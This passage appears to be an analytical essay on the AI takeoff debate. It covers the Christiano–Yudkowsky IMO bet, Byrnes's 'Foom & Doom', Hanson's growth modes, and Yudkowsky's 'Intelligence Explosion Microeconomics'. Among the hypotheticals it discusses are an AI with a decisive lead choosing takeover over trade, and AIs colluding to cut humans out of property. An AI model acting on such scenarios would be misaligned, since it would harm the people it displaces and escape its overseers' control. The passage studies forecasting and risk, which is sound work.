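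Yudkowsky rejected the test because he did not think economic output would give this warning. Laws and slow-moving industries could keep early AI out of most of the economy, while an AI that was good at AI research would not have to wait for them. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates a related point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Christiano could then be right about the underlying measure and Yudkowsky about what people experience.

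Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for disagreements that recent AI research could settle. In October 2021, they recorded one result that Yudkowsky considered an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, and said that if the result was real, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. A single impressive result can hardly falsify the gradual view unless someone has first stated how large a step that view allows.

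Betting on growth was no easier. While settling the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win a bet against this early only if the world was so close to ending that there was no time left for four such years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. Someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano about 10% more than Yudkowsky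 if none did. These ratios come from the forecasts, since 16% is twice 8%, and the 92% chance Christiano gave to no AI winning is about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later agreed that readers need not change their minds that much, because neither man had thought hard about the question.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that traders on prediction markets had thought this unlikely. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's score for DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the contest's president confirmed it. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers.

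Yudkowsky therefore had the better forecast. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions. He said in advance that a gold medal without solving that problem would change his mind in the same direction as solving it, but by less. DeepMind's 2024 system had solved that year's hardest problem, but it took far longer than the rules allow.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth. Google's score the year before had been 28, which earned a silver, and the gold took only one more solved problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* calls the 2025 performance incremental, because earlier AIs could already solve easy and medium problems and the new ones mainly did so more reliably. One participant in the discussion of the bet had guessed that most people working in deep learning would give gold a higher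 chance than 16%, and a public prediction market stood at 58% before one trader bet it down to 40%. The bet may have tested how well each man knew the state of the field more than whether progress comes in jumps. The gold medal would count against gradual progress only if Christiano's low estimate followed from his general view, and most people who expected gradual progress could have given a higher one.

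### A simple design that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, argued in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom" that smooth progress so far does not rule out a jump later. Like Yudkowsky, he points to humans' success in fields that evolution never prepared them for, and he stresses that they had no teacher to imitate. Byrnes attributes this success to a fairly simple learning method in the brain's cortex. He thinks researchers have not yet discovered this method, and that language models work differently because they get so much of their ability from imitating human writing.

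Byrnes's argument for a jump depends on the difference between an AI that imitates people and one that figures everything out for itself. An imitator becomes useful early, because even a poor copy of human writing contains human knowledge. A system that has to figure everything out looks useless beside a language model until it is nearly as good at this as a person, so companies would have little reason to use or even notice it before then. Byrnes guessed that the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and that training would need very little computing power by current standards. A small team could then pull far ahead even if the AI did not improve itself. Byrnes accepts Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version would exist, but rejects his premise that it would be nearly as useful.

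An obvious objection is that somebody should have found such a simple method by now. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest one reason it could have been missed. A design that improves faster with scale may look no better than its rivals in a small experiment, or even worse, so researchers could already have tried a better one and dropped it. But a design overlooked for this reason needs a lot of computation to show its advantage, and Byrnes's small team would not have that much. Language models could also find the method first, which would remove the surprise. If they are already doing much of the world's AI research when the new design appears, it will have to overtake them and the companies that run them.

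## Economic growth history and shared innovation

A small team that found the right design, as in Byrnes's scenario, would have to outpace a whole industry. Hanson doubted that any team could, and his main evidence was the history of the world economy. Growth has sped up enormously a few times, but he thought that each time, the people who started it gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the time before.

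### Growth that doubles in weeks

Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean a long period in which the human economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he looked for such periods in estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The table gives the results from his preferred version of the analysis.

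| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | over 9.2 so far |

If the next jump is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson considered a case in which a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. In that year it raises the growth rate by only 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

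Hanson therefore expected extremely fast growth, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would cause it and whether one project could keep the gains. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for the wider audience of IEEE Spectrum, argues that an innovation in one sector can't transform the whole economy because each sector is too small. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American output. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything, even if it were no smarter than people. Factories could produce emulated workers much faster than people can raise and train children, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing.

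The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Hanson also tried a simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

His preferred model also depends on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. He attributed the gap to a slow transition from farming, which he said would be only half complete in 2020. The economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years by then, according to his formula. World output has actually been growing by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double.

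In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson used the economy's observed doubling time of fifteen years and past growth-rate jumps of 60 to 250 times. He wrote that the next mode would double in a week to a month, as he also told Yudkowsky, but dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives a range of three weeks to three months. Growth after a jump of the historical size would still be faster than any in recorded history, but the record doesn't give an exact doubling time.

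### Why feedback loops rarely explode

In "Fund UberTool?", a post about a company that secretly improves its own tools, Hanson described how he thought such jumps begin. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These relations can form circles, and when the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together very quickly. He wrote that such bursts of improvement usually end soon and very rarely change the growth rate of the world economy.

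Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an invention on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't act like that.

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson gave examples of more ordinary feedback loops. A larger population includes more inventors. Cheaper transport connects distant markets, which can then support more specialised trades, including those that improve transport. These loops have run for centuries, yet growth has mostly stayed exponential.

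Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that two opposing forces affect growth. Innovators use up the easiest ideas first, which slows growth, while a larger economy lets people explore more ideas, which speeds it up. Growth is also smoother in a system with more parts, because an improvement to any one part usually matters less, and the world economy has more parts than any other system. For example, a computer can double in power without making its owner much faster at word processing, because most of the work is unchanged.

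This explains smooth growth better than it explains exponential growth. Growth stays exponential only if the two forces nearly cancel, which keeps the growth exponent close to 1. Hanson had evidence that they had nearly canceled for long periods, but he described no mechanism that would make them do so. His point about size also suggests that a single AI project should grow less smoothly than the world economy, because it has far fewer parts.

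Hanson's better argument was about how often explosive growth happens. He imagined a company that surveys many possible models of demand and finds that they fall into two groups, one in which it loses its investors' million dollars and one in which it soon makes billions. The company then cites the second group to ask for money. Investors should refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. Yudkowsky's "flatline or foom" argument had a similar form. Yudkowsky replied that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law of diminishing returns can rule out such growth. Hanson said he was not claiming that explosive growth never happens, only that finding models that predict it is little evidence that it will happen.

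### What counts as a similar case

Hanson called his method an outside view in *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008). He warned that people who imagine a future event in detail forget how quickly their errors build up, and argued that they do better to start from the statistics of similar cases.

In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's choice of similar cases already assumed the answer. Hanson used the word "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky wrote that doing so was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there." Anyone who accepts this category will expect AI to resemble its other members, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI belongs in it.

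Yudkowsky distinguished between grouping things by resemblance and reasoning about causes, and he wanted the second kind of argument about AI. For example, someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A person who knows what the poison does to the connection between nerves and muscles could make the same prediction without having seen anyone drink it.

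He had given the causal argument two days earlier, in "The Weak Inside View". The statistics behind Moore's law all come from a period when the engineers were human and their neurons ran at a constant speed. If much faster minds take over the engineering, there is no reason to expect the old rate to continue. Extrapolating from the jumps to farming and industry has the same problem, because human brains hardly changed during either.

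Brains did change in one of Hanson's jumps, the arrival of humans, and that jump was no larger than the others. But Hanson calculated its size by comparing the doubling time of brain size with the doubling time of the human economy, and he says in his own paper that these aren't directly comparable. The jump therefore can't settle the question, though it would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky if the two doubling times were comparable.

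Hanson replied that he had taken his concepts from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, and had not made up a list of events and looked for a pattern. Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden rise in the growth of a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and growth economists had many concepts for describing such systems.

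In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson added that new concepts should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested only on the world before humans, would have let an observer predict human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His rule could therefore fail for the kind of event they were discussing, although he could reply that an untested theory would probably have failed too.

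Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson applied the rule to himself. Hanson had offered his paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" as an example of a promising approach. Yudkowsky found that the machines in its model became cheaper but never thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that the simplest standard models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. When Yudkowsky objected that extra researchers are no substitute for faster ones, Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

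That agreement limits Hanson's appeal to experience. Economists have tested their models on human populations, whose speed of thought hardly varies, so those tests could not show whether a model that combines speed with population size handles the difference between them correctly. The models are better tested on trade, investment and the spread of ideas, which matter more to the question of who would share the gains. Yudkowsky's concepts had no comparable record of testing on either question.

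In 2010, Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He could group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the change from evolved designs to human ones, and conclude that forecasts based on earlier trends would be far too conservative. Whichever forecast came true, its supporters could say afterwards that AI had resembled their examples. He accepted that an outside view works well for students who always expect to finish their homework ten days early and finish one day early, because there are many cases and the same causes operate each time. Hanson had only a few growth modes, and their causes were in dispute. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to accuse him of using one projection to end the discussion. Yudkowsky said that Hanson did not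 usually do this, but had done so in the June 2008 post.

### One continuous acceleration, or several jumps?

Later researchers asked whether the historical record contains separate growth modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers it undisputed that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. He writes that this could be due either to a new mode or to continuous acceleration.

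Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises as the world economy gets larger (a growth exponent above 1). His model also includes random events that push the economy above or below the trend. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At 30% a year, output would double about every two and a half years, which is far slower than in Hanson's next mode.

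Hanson considered a hyperbolic curve and rejected it. The best one he found had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But his preferred model was bound to fit the 54 data points more closely, because it had eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has only two or three.

The early data can't show whether growth followed Hanson's series of exponential modes or a hyperbolic curve. His foraging mode rests mainly on two population estimates, of about 10,000 individuals two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 years ago. The genetic study he relied on found only that it could not reject exponential growth over the period. In 2020, Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel raised the same problem with the hyperbolic curve. As far as he could tell, the usual population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book from the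 1970s. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there was almost no evidence of a long hyperbolic trend leading up to it. A one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well.

Roodman agreed that the data were very bad, and doubted that elaborate mathematics was more informative than an informal argument. But he pointed out that if a forecaster arguing informally proposes a curve without saying how far the data may stray from it, any curve fits, because every mismatch can count as error.

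The recent slowdown is a more serious problem for Roodman's curve. In his article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes the slowdown to smaller families. For most of the past ten thousand years, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who produced more ideas, so growth accelerated. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and income per person in those countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

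On this account, growth accelerated early on because people could turn extra output into extra workers, and it will not accelerate that way again unless they can. AI that could replace human workers would make this possible, because a company could spend its income on more AI workers. This mechanism is close to the cause Hanson proposed in 2008, but it doesn't depend on his estimates of past growth modes. It could also produce very fast growth without improving the design of each mind, although growth would then depend on how quickly people can build the necessary machines.

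### Who keeps the gains

Hanson gave three reasons in *Outside View of Singularity* why each speed-up had given those who started it less of an advantage than the one before. The first is that a head start lasted fewer generations each time. If a generation is 25 years, a lead of one doubling time gave early foragers about 9,000 generations to displace their rivals, early farmers about 36, and early industrialists less than one. He admitted that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts, and a program that can copy itself in minutes would reverse the trend.

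His other reasons were that people had become better at sharing information and that their economies had become more dependent on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which learned from it and traded with it. Western Europe as a whole gained more on the rest of the world. A commenter replied that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because others can see how they work, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

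In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that futurists tend to imagine small groups that produce everything for themselves, like the tribes in which humans evolved. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade with the rest of the world become more capable still. Yudkowsky offered ordinary computers as an exception, since they do almost all their work on their own chips even though sending data to a distant specialised processor costs very little. Hanson answered that the best arrangement might change in either direction as technology changed.

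Yudkowsky made his main case for local gains in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He argued that two AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Even two copies of one program, if they had learned the concept of an apple separately, would have stored it in different internal languages. In 2008, AI programmers could sometimes get raw data from elsewhere, but they did not buy ready-made learning to plug into a new system. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer. An AI able to understand a rival's improvement and adapt it to its own design could do AI research itself, and Yudkowsky thought takeoff should already have started by then.

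Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few. Inventors once tried steam cars and pneumatic tubes for mail, for example. Once customers and suppliers agree on a standard, developers can use one another's work, and those who insist on their own design tend to fall behind. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would have more. He accepted that barriers to sharing would matter if they resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees, who could not copy language, more than those between early industrial countries.

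A leading project would also need a reason to share, and ordinary commercial motives might not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a decisive lead that could gain, in his illustrative figures, 10 units of value by trading with others and 1,000 by taking over. Hanson thought talk of a winner-take-all race could bring one about. He noted that most conflicts take place within systems of law and property, where the winners seldom do the losers much harm. He suggested that competing developers could exchange shares so that each would profit if another won.

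Sharing among AI projects might still leave most people out. Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of self-improving AIs to a country where nobody can invest, because humans could not install the new improvements in their brains. Hanson agreed that wages might fall too low for most people to live on, but he expected people who owned land or businesses that supplied the machines to grow rich about as fast as the economy grew. That would require the AIs to keep respecting human property, and Yudkowsky thought they could easily agree among themselves to cut humans out. Hanson answered that to keep the peace with one another, the AIs would need the same institutions that protect human property, and would be reluctant to damage them.

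### How large is a lead of a few months?

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Google's and OpenAI's models had already tied at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

So far, AI development looks much more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. Developers have largely settled on one design, the transformer, and ideas spread between companies through papers, employees and products. An open-weight model is very close to the ready-made learning that nobody could buy in 2008, because a developer can download it and train it further without repeating the work that went into it. But the exchange isn't equal, because companies that keep their weights secret can still study what others publish.

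Yudkowsky could answer that the test hasn't begun, because he expected gains to stay local once an AI could drive its own improvement, and people still do part of the work on today's models. Public models are also weak evidence of what a company is using internally. A company that used its best system only for its own research would be following UberTool's plan, and its rivals might not learn how far ahead it was.

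How much a lead matters also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's current level six months later.

| Leader's capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over the follower |
|---|---|
| year | 1.4 times |
| three months | 4 times |
| month | 64 times |
| week | about 67 million times |

A head start that hardly matters at today's pace could therefore become decisive without getting any longer. Hanson avoided this result by assuming that a head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, so that followers catch up faster when growth is faster. This is reasonable if the followers also have AI that speeds up their work, or if they can learn by questioning the leader's model, but much less so if they have to wait for an employee to change jobs or for the leader to publish its methods.

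Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a project with a one-day lead in running emulated researchers, in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. Within a couple of hours, the researchers might be thinking a million times faster than humans. A full day at that speed would give them more than 2,700 years of thinking time before the next project started. They could gain this much from a one-day lead only because they could also build new computers in minutes. Today's AI companies buy most of their chips from outside suppliers, which take months to make them and also sell to competing AI companies.

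## Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics, the 2013 formalisation

Hanson and Yudkowsky finished the 2008 debate without writing down the growth curves that their arguments required. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI described it as an explanation of one of the open problems in its research programme. This is fair, because the report contains far more about how to solve the problem than about the solution.

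Yudkowsky proposed turning each position on the intelligence explosion into a set of return-on-investment curves. Each curve would relate an investment, such as computing power or years of research, to the ability it produces. People who held the position would then say which curves past observations rule out and predict the future from the rest. He chose the word "microeconomics" because it is the study of how individual agents, such as firms, invest to get the highest return, and he expected an AI to do the same.

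Yudkowsky wanted curves that describe causes, and he drew on an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Lucas pointed out that they had observed this while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relation shifted. Yudkowsky thought every growth curve from human history had the same weakness, because human brains had hardly changed while people were recording the data.

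*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to hit small targets in many different fields without wasting computation. Yudkowsky did not want much to depend on this definition, because people could ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was. He also warned that a definition can settle the question by accident. One earlier author had counted a program as improving itself only if its shortest possible description got longer. By that standard, an isolated program can improve only at a logarithmic rate, but this doesn't prevent an AI from rewriting its code and inventing powerful technology. Yudkowsky asked how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could and faced only obstacles that already exist, setting aside what it might want and whether governments might stop it.

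He planned the work in three steps:

1. Write out each position as curves exact enough for anyone to calculate their consequences.
2. Put the positions into a common format, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations seem to contradict them.
3. Build one model that covers all plausible curves, give each a probability, and update the probabilities on the historical evidence.

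Yudkowsky did not carry out any of these steps. The few equations in the report come mostly from population genetics and his earlier model of researchers who run on their own chips. Most of the rest is informal argument for his own position. He concluded, by judgment rather than calculation, that history rules out most regular curves that would not lead to a foom. He thought the full project would take at least a PhD thesis, and that even the third step would answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or no.

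### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky sorted existing positions by k, the multiplication factor he had taken from Fermi's pile. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Equal gains in ability need exponentially more computing power, a million copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one, and AI is seldom worth what it costs to build. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

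Yudkowsky took the point about short reinvestment cycles from reactor physics. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared after a delay. Without them, the neutron multiplication factor k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. Waiting for new chip factories would slow an AI in the same way, so he expected it to improve its software first. He remarked that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is much worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The hourly gains would multiply to about 6,300-fold in a year, but only if the AI could find 8,760 of them in a row.

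Yudkowsky's first formula for the fizzle, which assumed logarithmic returns, became undefined after a few terms, as readers noticed in comments on *New report*, his LessWrong post announcing the work. The corrected formula converges, but only because each round adds the latest return to the original investment and discards the earlier ones. If the AI keeps all its gains, the formula becomes dy/dt = log(y), as Yudkowsky wrote in reply. Growth under this rule is slow but never stops. Like the 2008 argument, the report therefore mixes up gains that run out with gains that only slow down.

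### One chess record, several curves

Chess is the report's clearest case of evidence that seems to support opposite conclusions. In the Elo rating system for chess, a given gap between two players' ratings always implies the same expected result. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent.

When the same program runs on faster computers, each doubling of speed lets it look a roughly fixed distance further ahead and adds a roughly fixed number of rating points. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces steady gains in rating, as in the fizzle.

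The returns look much better when measured by the program's odds of winning instead of its rating. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a factor of 1.41 per doubling, so they double each time computing power quadruples. The odds therefore grow as the square root of computing power, while the rating grows logarithmically. Both units describe the same games, and nothing about chess determines which is closer to "intelligence".

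Yudkowsky also estimated the contribution of better software by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a program for ordinary computers from about a decade later. He put Deep Blue's rating at around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, and Deep Rybka's at 3,202 on 2.4 billion (the paper also gives 2.8 billion). Deep Rybka should score about 95% against Deep Blue with less than a quarter of the computing power. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, its better software was worth roughly 1,500 times as much hardware.

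That last figure is almost certainly too high. Deep Blue did most of its chess calculation on hundreds of custom chips, which the 11.8 billion leaves out. The two ratings also come from different sets of opponents, and Deep Blue played very few public games.

| What goes in | What comes out | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, same program | Rating | The same gain for each doubling |
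| Computing power, same program | Odds against a fixed opponent | Roughly a square root, at 60 points per doubling |
| A decade of work on programs | Rating | About 500 points more, with less computing power |

A supporter of the fizzle can point to the first row and a supporter of the explosion to the third. Yudkowsky answered that both rows are true but describe different inputs, so a good model has to fit both. He suggested treating a program's strength as a function of its computing power and the time engineers had spent on it, and the engineers' output as a function of their own intelligence. The chess record can't show how output varies with intelligence in this way, because the engineers were always human. It also can't show whether returns to their work were rising or falling, since the report has no figure for how much work they did.

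### Larger, faster and better-designed minds

An AI with more computing power could use it to run more minds, larger minds or faster minds, or to search for a better mind design. Yudkowsky expected the lowest returns from extra minds and the highest from better design. He placed size and speed in between, without ranking one against the other ("quantity < (size, speed) < quality").

He supported each part of the ranking with a general fact about computing. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse is not always true. Splitting a processor into ten parts that can barely communicate never improves its performance, and makes it much worse on many problems. As for design, people who need a computer to play chess are usually better off running a new program on a ten-year-old machine than a ten-year-old program on a new machine.

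Hanson had modelled an economy of many copied minds, none better designed than a human. Commenting on a draft, he said that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean the modeller considers it negligible, because every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that leaving out all three of the better investments would predictably make the forecast too low.

The ranking shows where an AI should invest first, but not how quickly any of these investments stops yielding gains, which matters more to the argument about returns.

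The curves also affect one another. A million-dollar improvement that raises output by 1% is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and a very good one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, better algorithms and more hardware each increase the benefit an AI gets from the other, so gains can multiply.

A footnote in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" describes the opposite case. Suppose a meal consists of one hot dog and one bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If a machine makes buns with no work, ten meals still take 55 units, so 54 units still produce only nine. An AI could improve one part of its thinking until it needs almost no work and gain nearly nothing, because another part still limits it. Yudkowsky argued that human evolution was more like the earlier case than this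 one, citing the growth of the brain, but he had no way to tell which would apply to an AI.

### Faster minds or more minds

The case for speed rests on tasks in which each step depends on the last. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Yudkowsky called the number of steps that a process can complete one after another its "serial causal depth". A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, so a thought that takes one second can't contain a chain of a million steps. A processor from 2013 could complete about 10<sup>14</sup> steps in a day. A single conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks.

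Faster thinking may not speed up research that has to wait for equipment or data. Yudkowsky accepted that doubling the speed of every astronomer would mostly make the wait for telescope time feel twice as long. But he noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggested that research was limited more by researchers than by equipment. Several readers replied that their laboratories did not close. One had spent about three months building an experiment and almost a year collecting data from it around the clock.

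Another reader pointed out that even a small share of work done at human speed limits the overall speedup. If people or factories do a tenth of the work at their old pace, infinitely fast computers can make the whole process only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky replied in the report that an AI held up by slow equipment would put its effort into better equipment. He granted that building it could take much longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that this might prevent a very rapid rise in intelligence. When he was younger, he had thought hardware speed was likely to be a main cause of an intelligence explosion, but he no longer did.

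Yudkowsky used another chess game as evidence about the returns on adding more minds. In 1999, Kasparov played against the World Team, which more than 50,000 people joined over the internet. Four young chess stars and a master advised them, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky first took this as a sign that 5,000 brains could not beat one very good brain. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence. In the LessWrong discussion, he guessed that teams scale fairly well up to five people and that returns get much worse somewhere between five and a hundred.

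Yudkowsky saw science as a larger version of the same problem. The number of scientists had grown enormously, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. One explanation he considered was that problems may get harder as researchers solve the easier ones, or that discoveries may have to come in sequence. In either case, a large population of AIs would face the same obstacle. Another was that people's long education, slow communication and clumsy institutions may hold science back, and AIs could avoid much of this.

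Yudkowsky favoured the second kind of explanation but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. Some readers thought the first more likely, citing physics experiments on which thousands of people spend twenty years. Much of the dispute over AI research depends on which explanation is right, because slow progress would be a warning about AI under one and almost irrelevant under the other.

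He made a similar judgment about how much thinking an AI would have to outdo. Seven billion brains might together perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second, but most people are not scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things and duplicate one another's learning. He therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to AI. He did not estimate how much these factors reduce the total, so this remains a guess.

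### How capable must an AI be to start?

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could start with much less than the machine Good began from, which was far beyond any human. Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper, although it may have taken between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms.

Yudkowsky looked for a middle ground between natural selection and human engineers. An AI might make worse design choices than a human programmer but far more of them, and it might make better choices than natural selection with far fewer trials. Unlike natural selection, it could use each improvement in its next search.

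Yudkowsky had already raised the opposite possibility in 2008, that self-improvement stalls below some level. For example, a mouse trying to redesign mice would probably do no better than chance.

For an upper limit, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with von Neumann's ability that could think faster than human researchers and run many lines of research at once. He reasoned that if this AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His own median estimate, which he said mostly reflected ignorance, was somewhere between this AI and an improved version of the optimizing compiler. The upper limit could still be too low. The fast von Neumann would very probably make the next improvement, but a self-sustaining rise needs each improvement to lead to enough others, and even a brilliant AI could find too few.

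### Sandberg's survey and Bostrom's formula

Yudkowsky's report opens with the lack of models of an intelligence explosion, a gap that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had identified three years earlier. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a paper for a workshop in March 2010, reviewed models that ranged from rough sketches to full theories of economic growth. Nearly all of them described technology or the economy, and he found that even slightly increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. He thought that filling the gap might be the most important problem in the field, and also the hardest, because it seems to require some understanding of minds beyond the human level. His survey supplies the mathematics of runaway growth, and Yudkowsky asks whether a mind improving itself would meet the conditions for it.

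Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises an argument he developed with Carl Shulman about how hardware and software interact. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until they have more hardware, so growth starts at the pace of chip-making. If software limits AI, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI or a much faster version. Pessimists about software should therefore expect a later but sharper rise.

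This is more specific than anything in the 2013 report about how two inputs combine, although it assumes one of them is clearly the bottleneck. Developers of language models increased their computing power and improved their software at the same time. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy, so developers can run many copies as soon as training ends, even if hardware was the bottleneck.

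In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the amount of skilled effort that the system's developers, the rest of the world and the system itself put into improving it. Yudkowsky used the phrase differently. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

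The formula separates effort from recalcitrance, which the growth exponent p combines. Suppose outside researchers contribute 10 units of effort, an AI contributes as much effort as it has ability, and recalcitrance stays at 1. When the AI's ability is 1, the researchers do ten-elevenths of the work and ability grows at a nearly constant rate. Once its ability passes 10, the AI does most of the work, and growth becomes close to exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, the AI's extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and growth eventually becomes linear. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to ability, growth is explosive.

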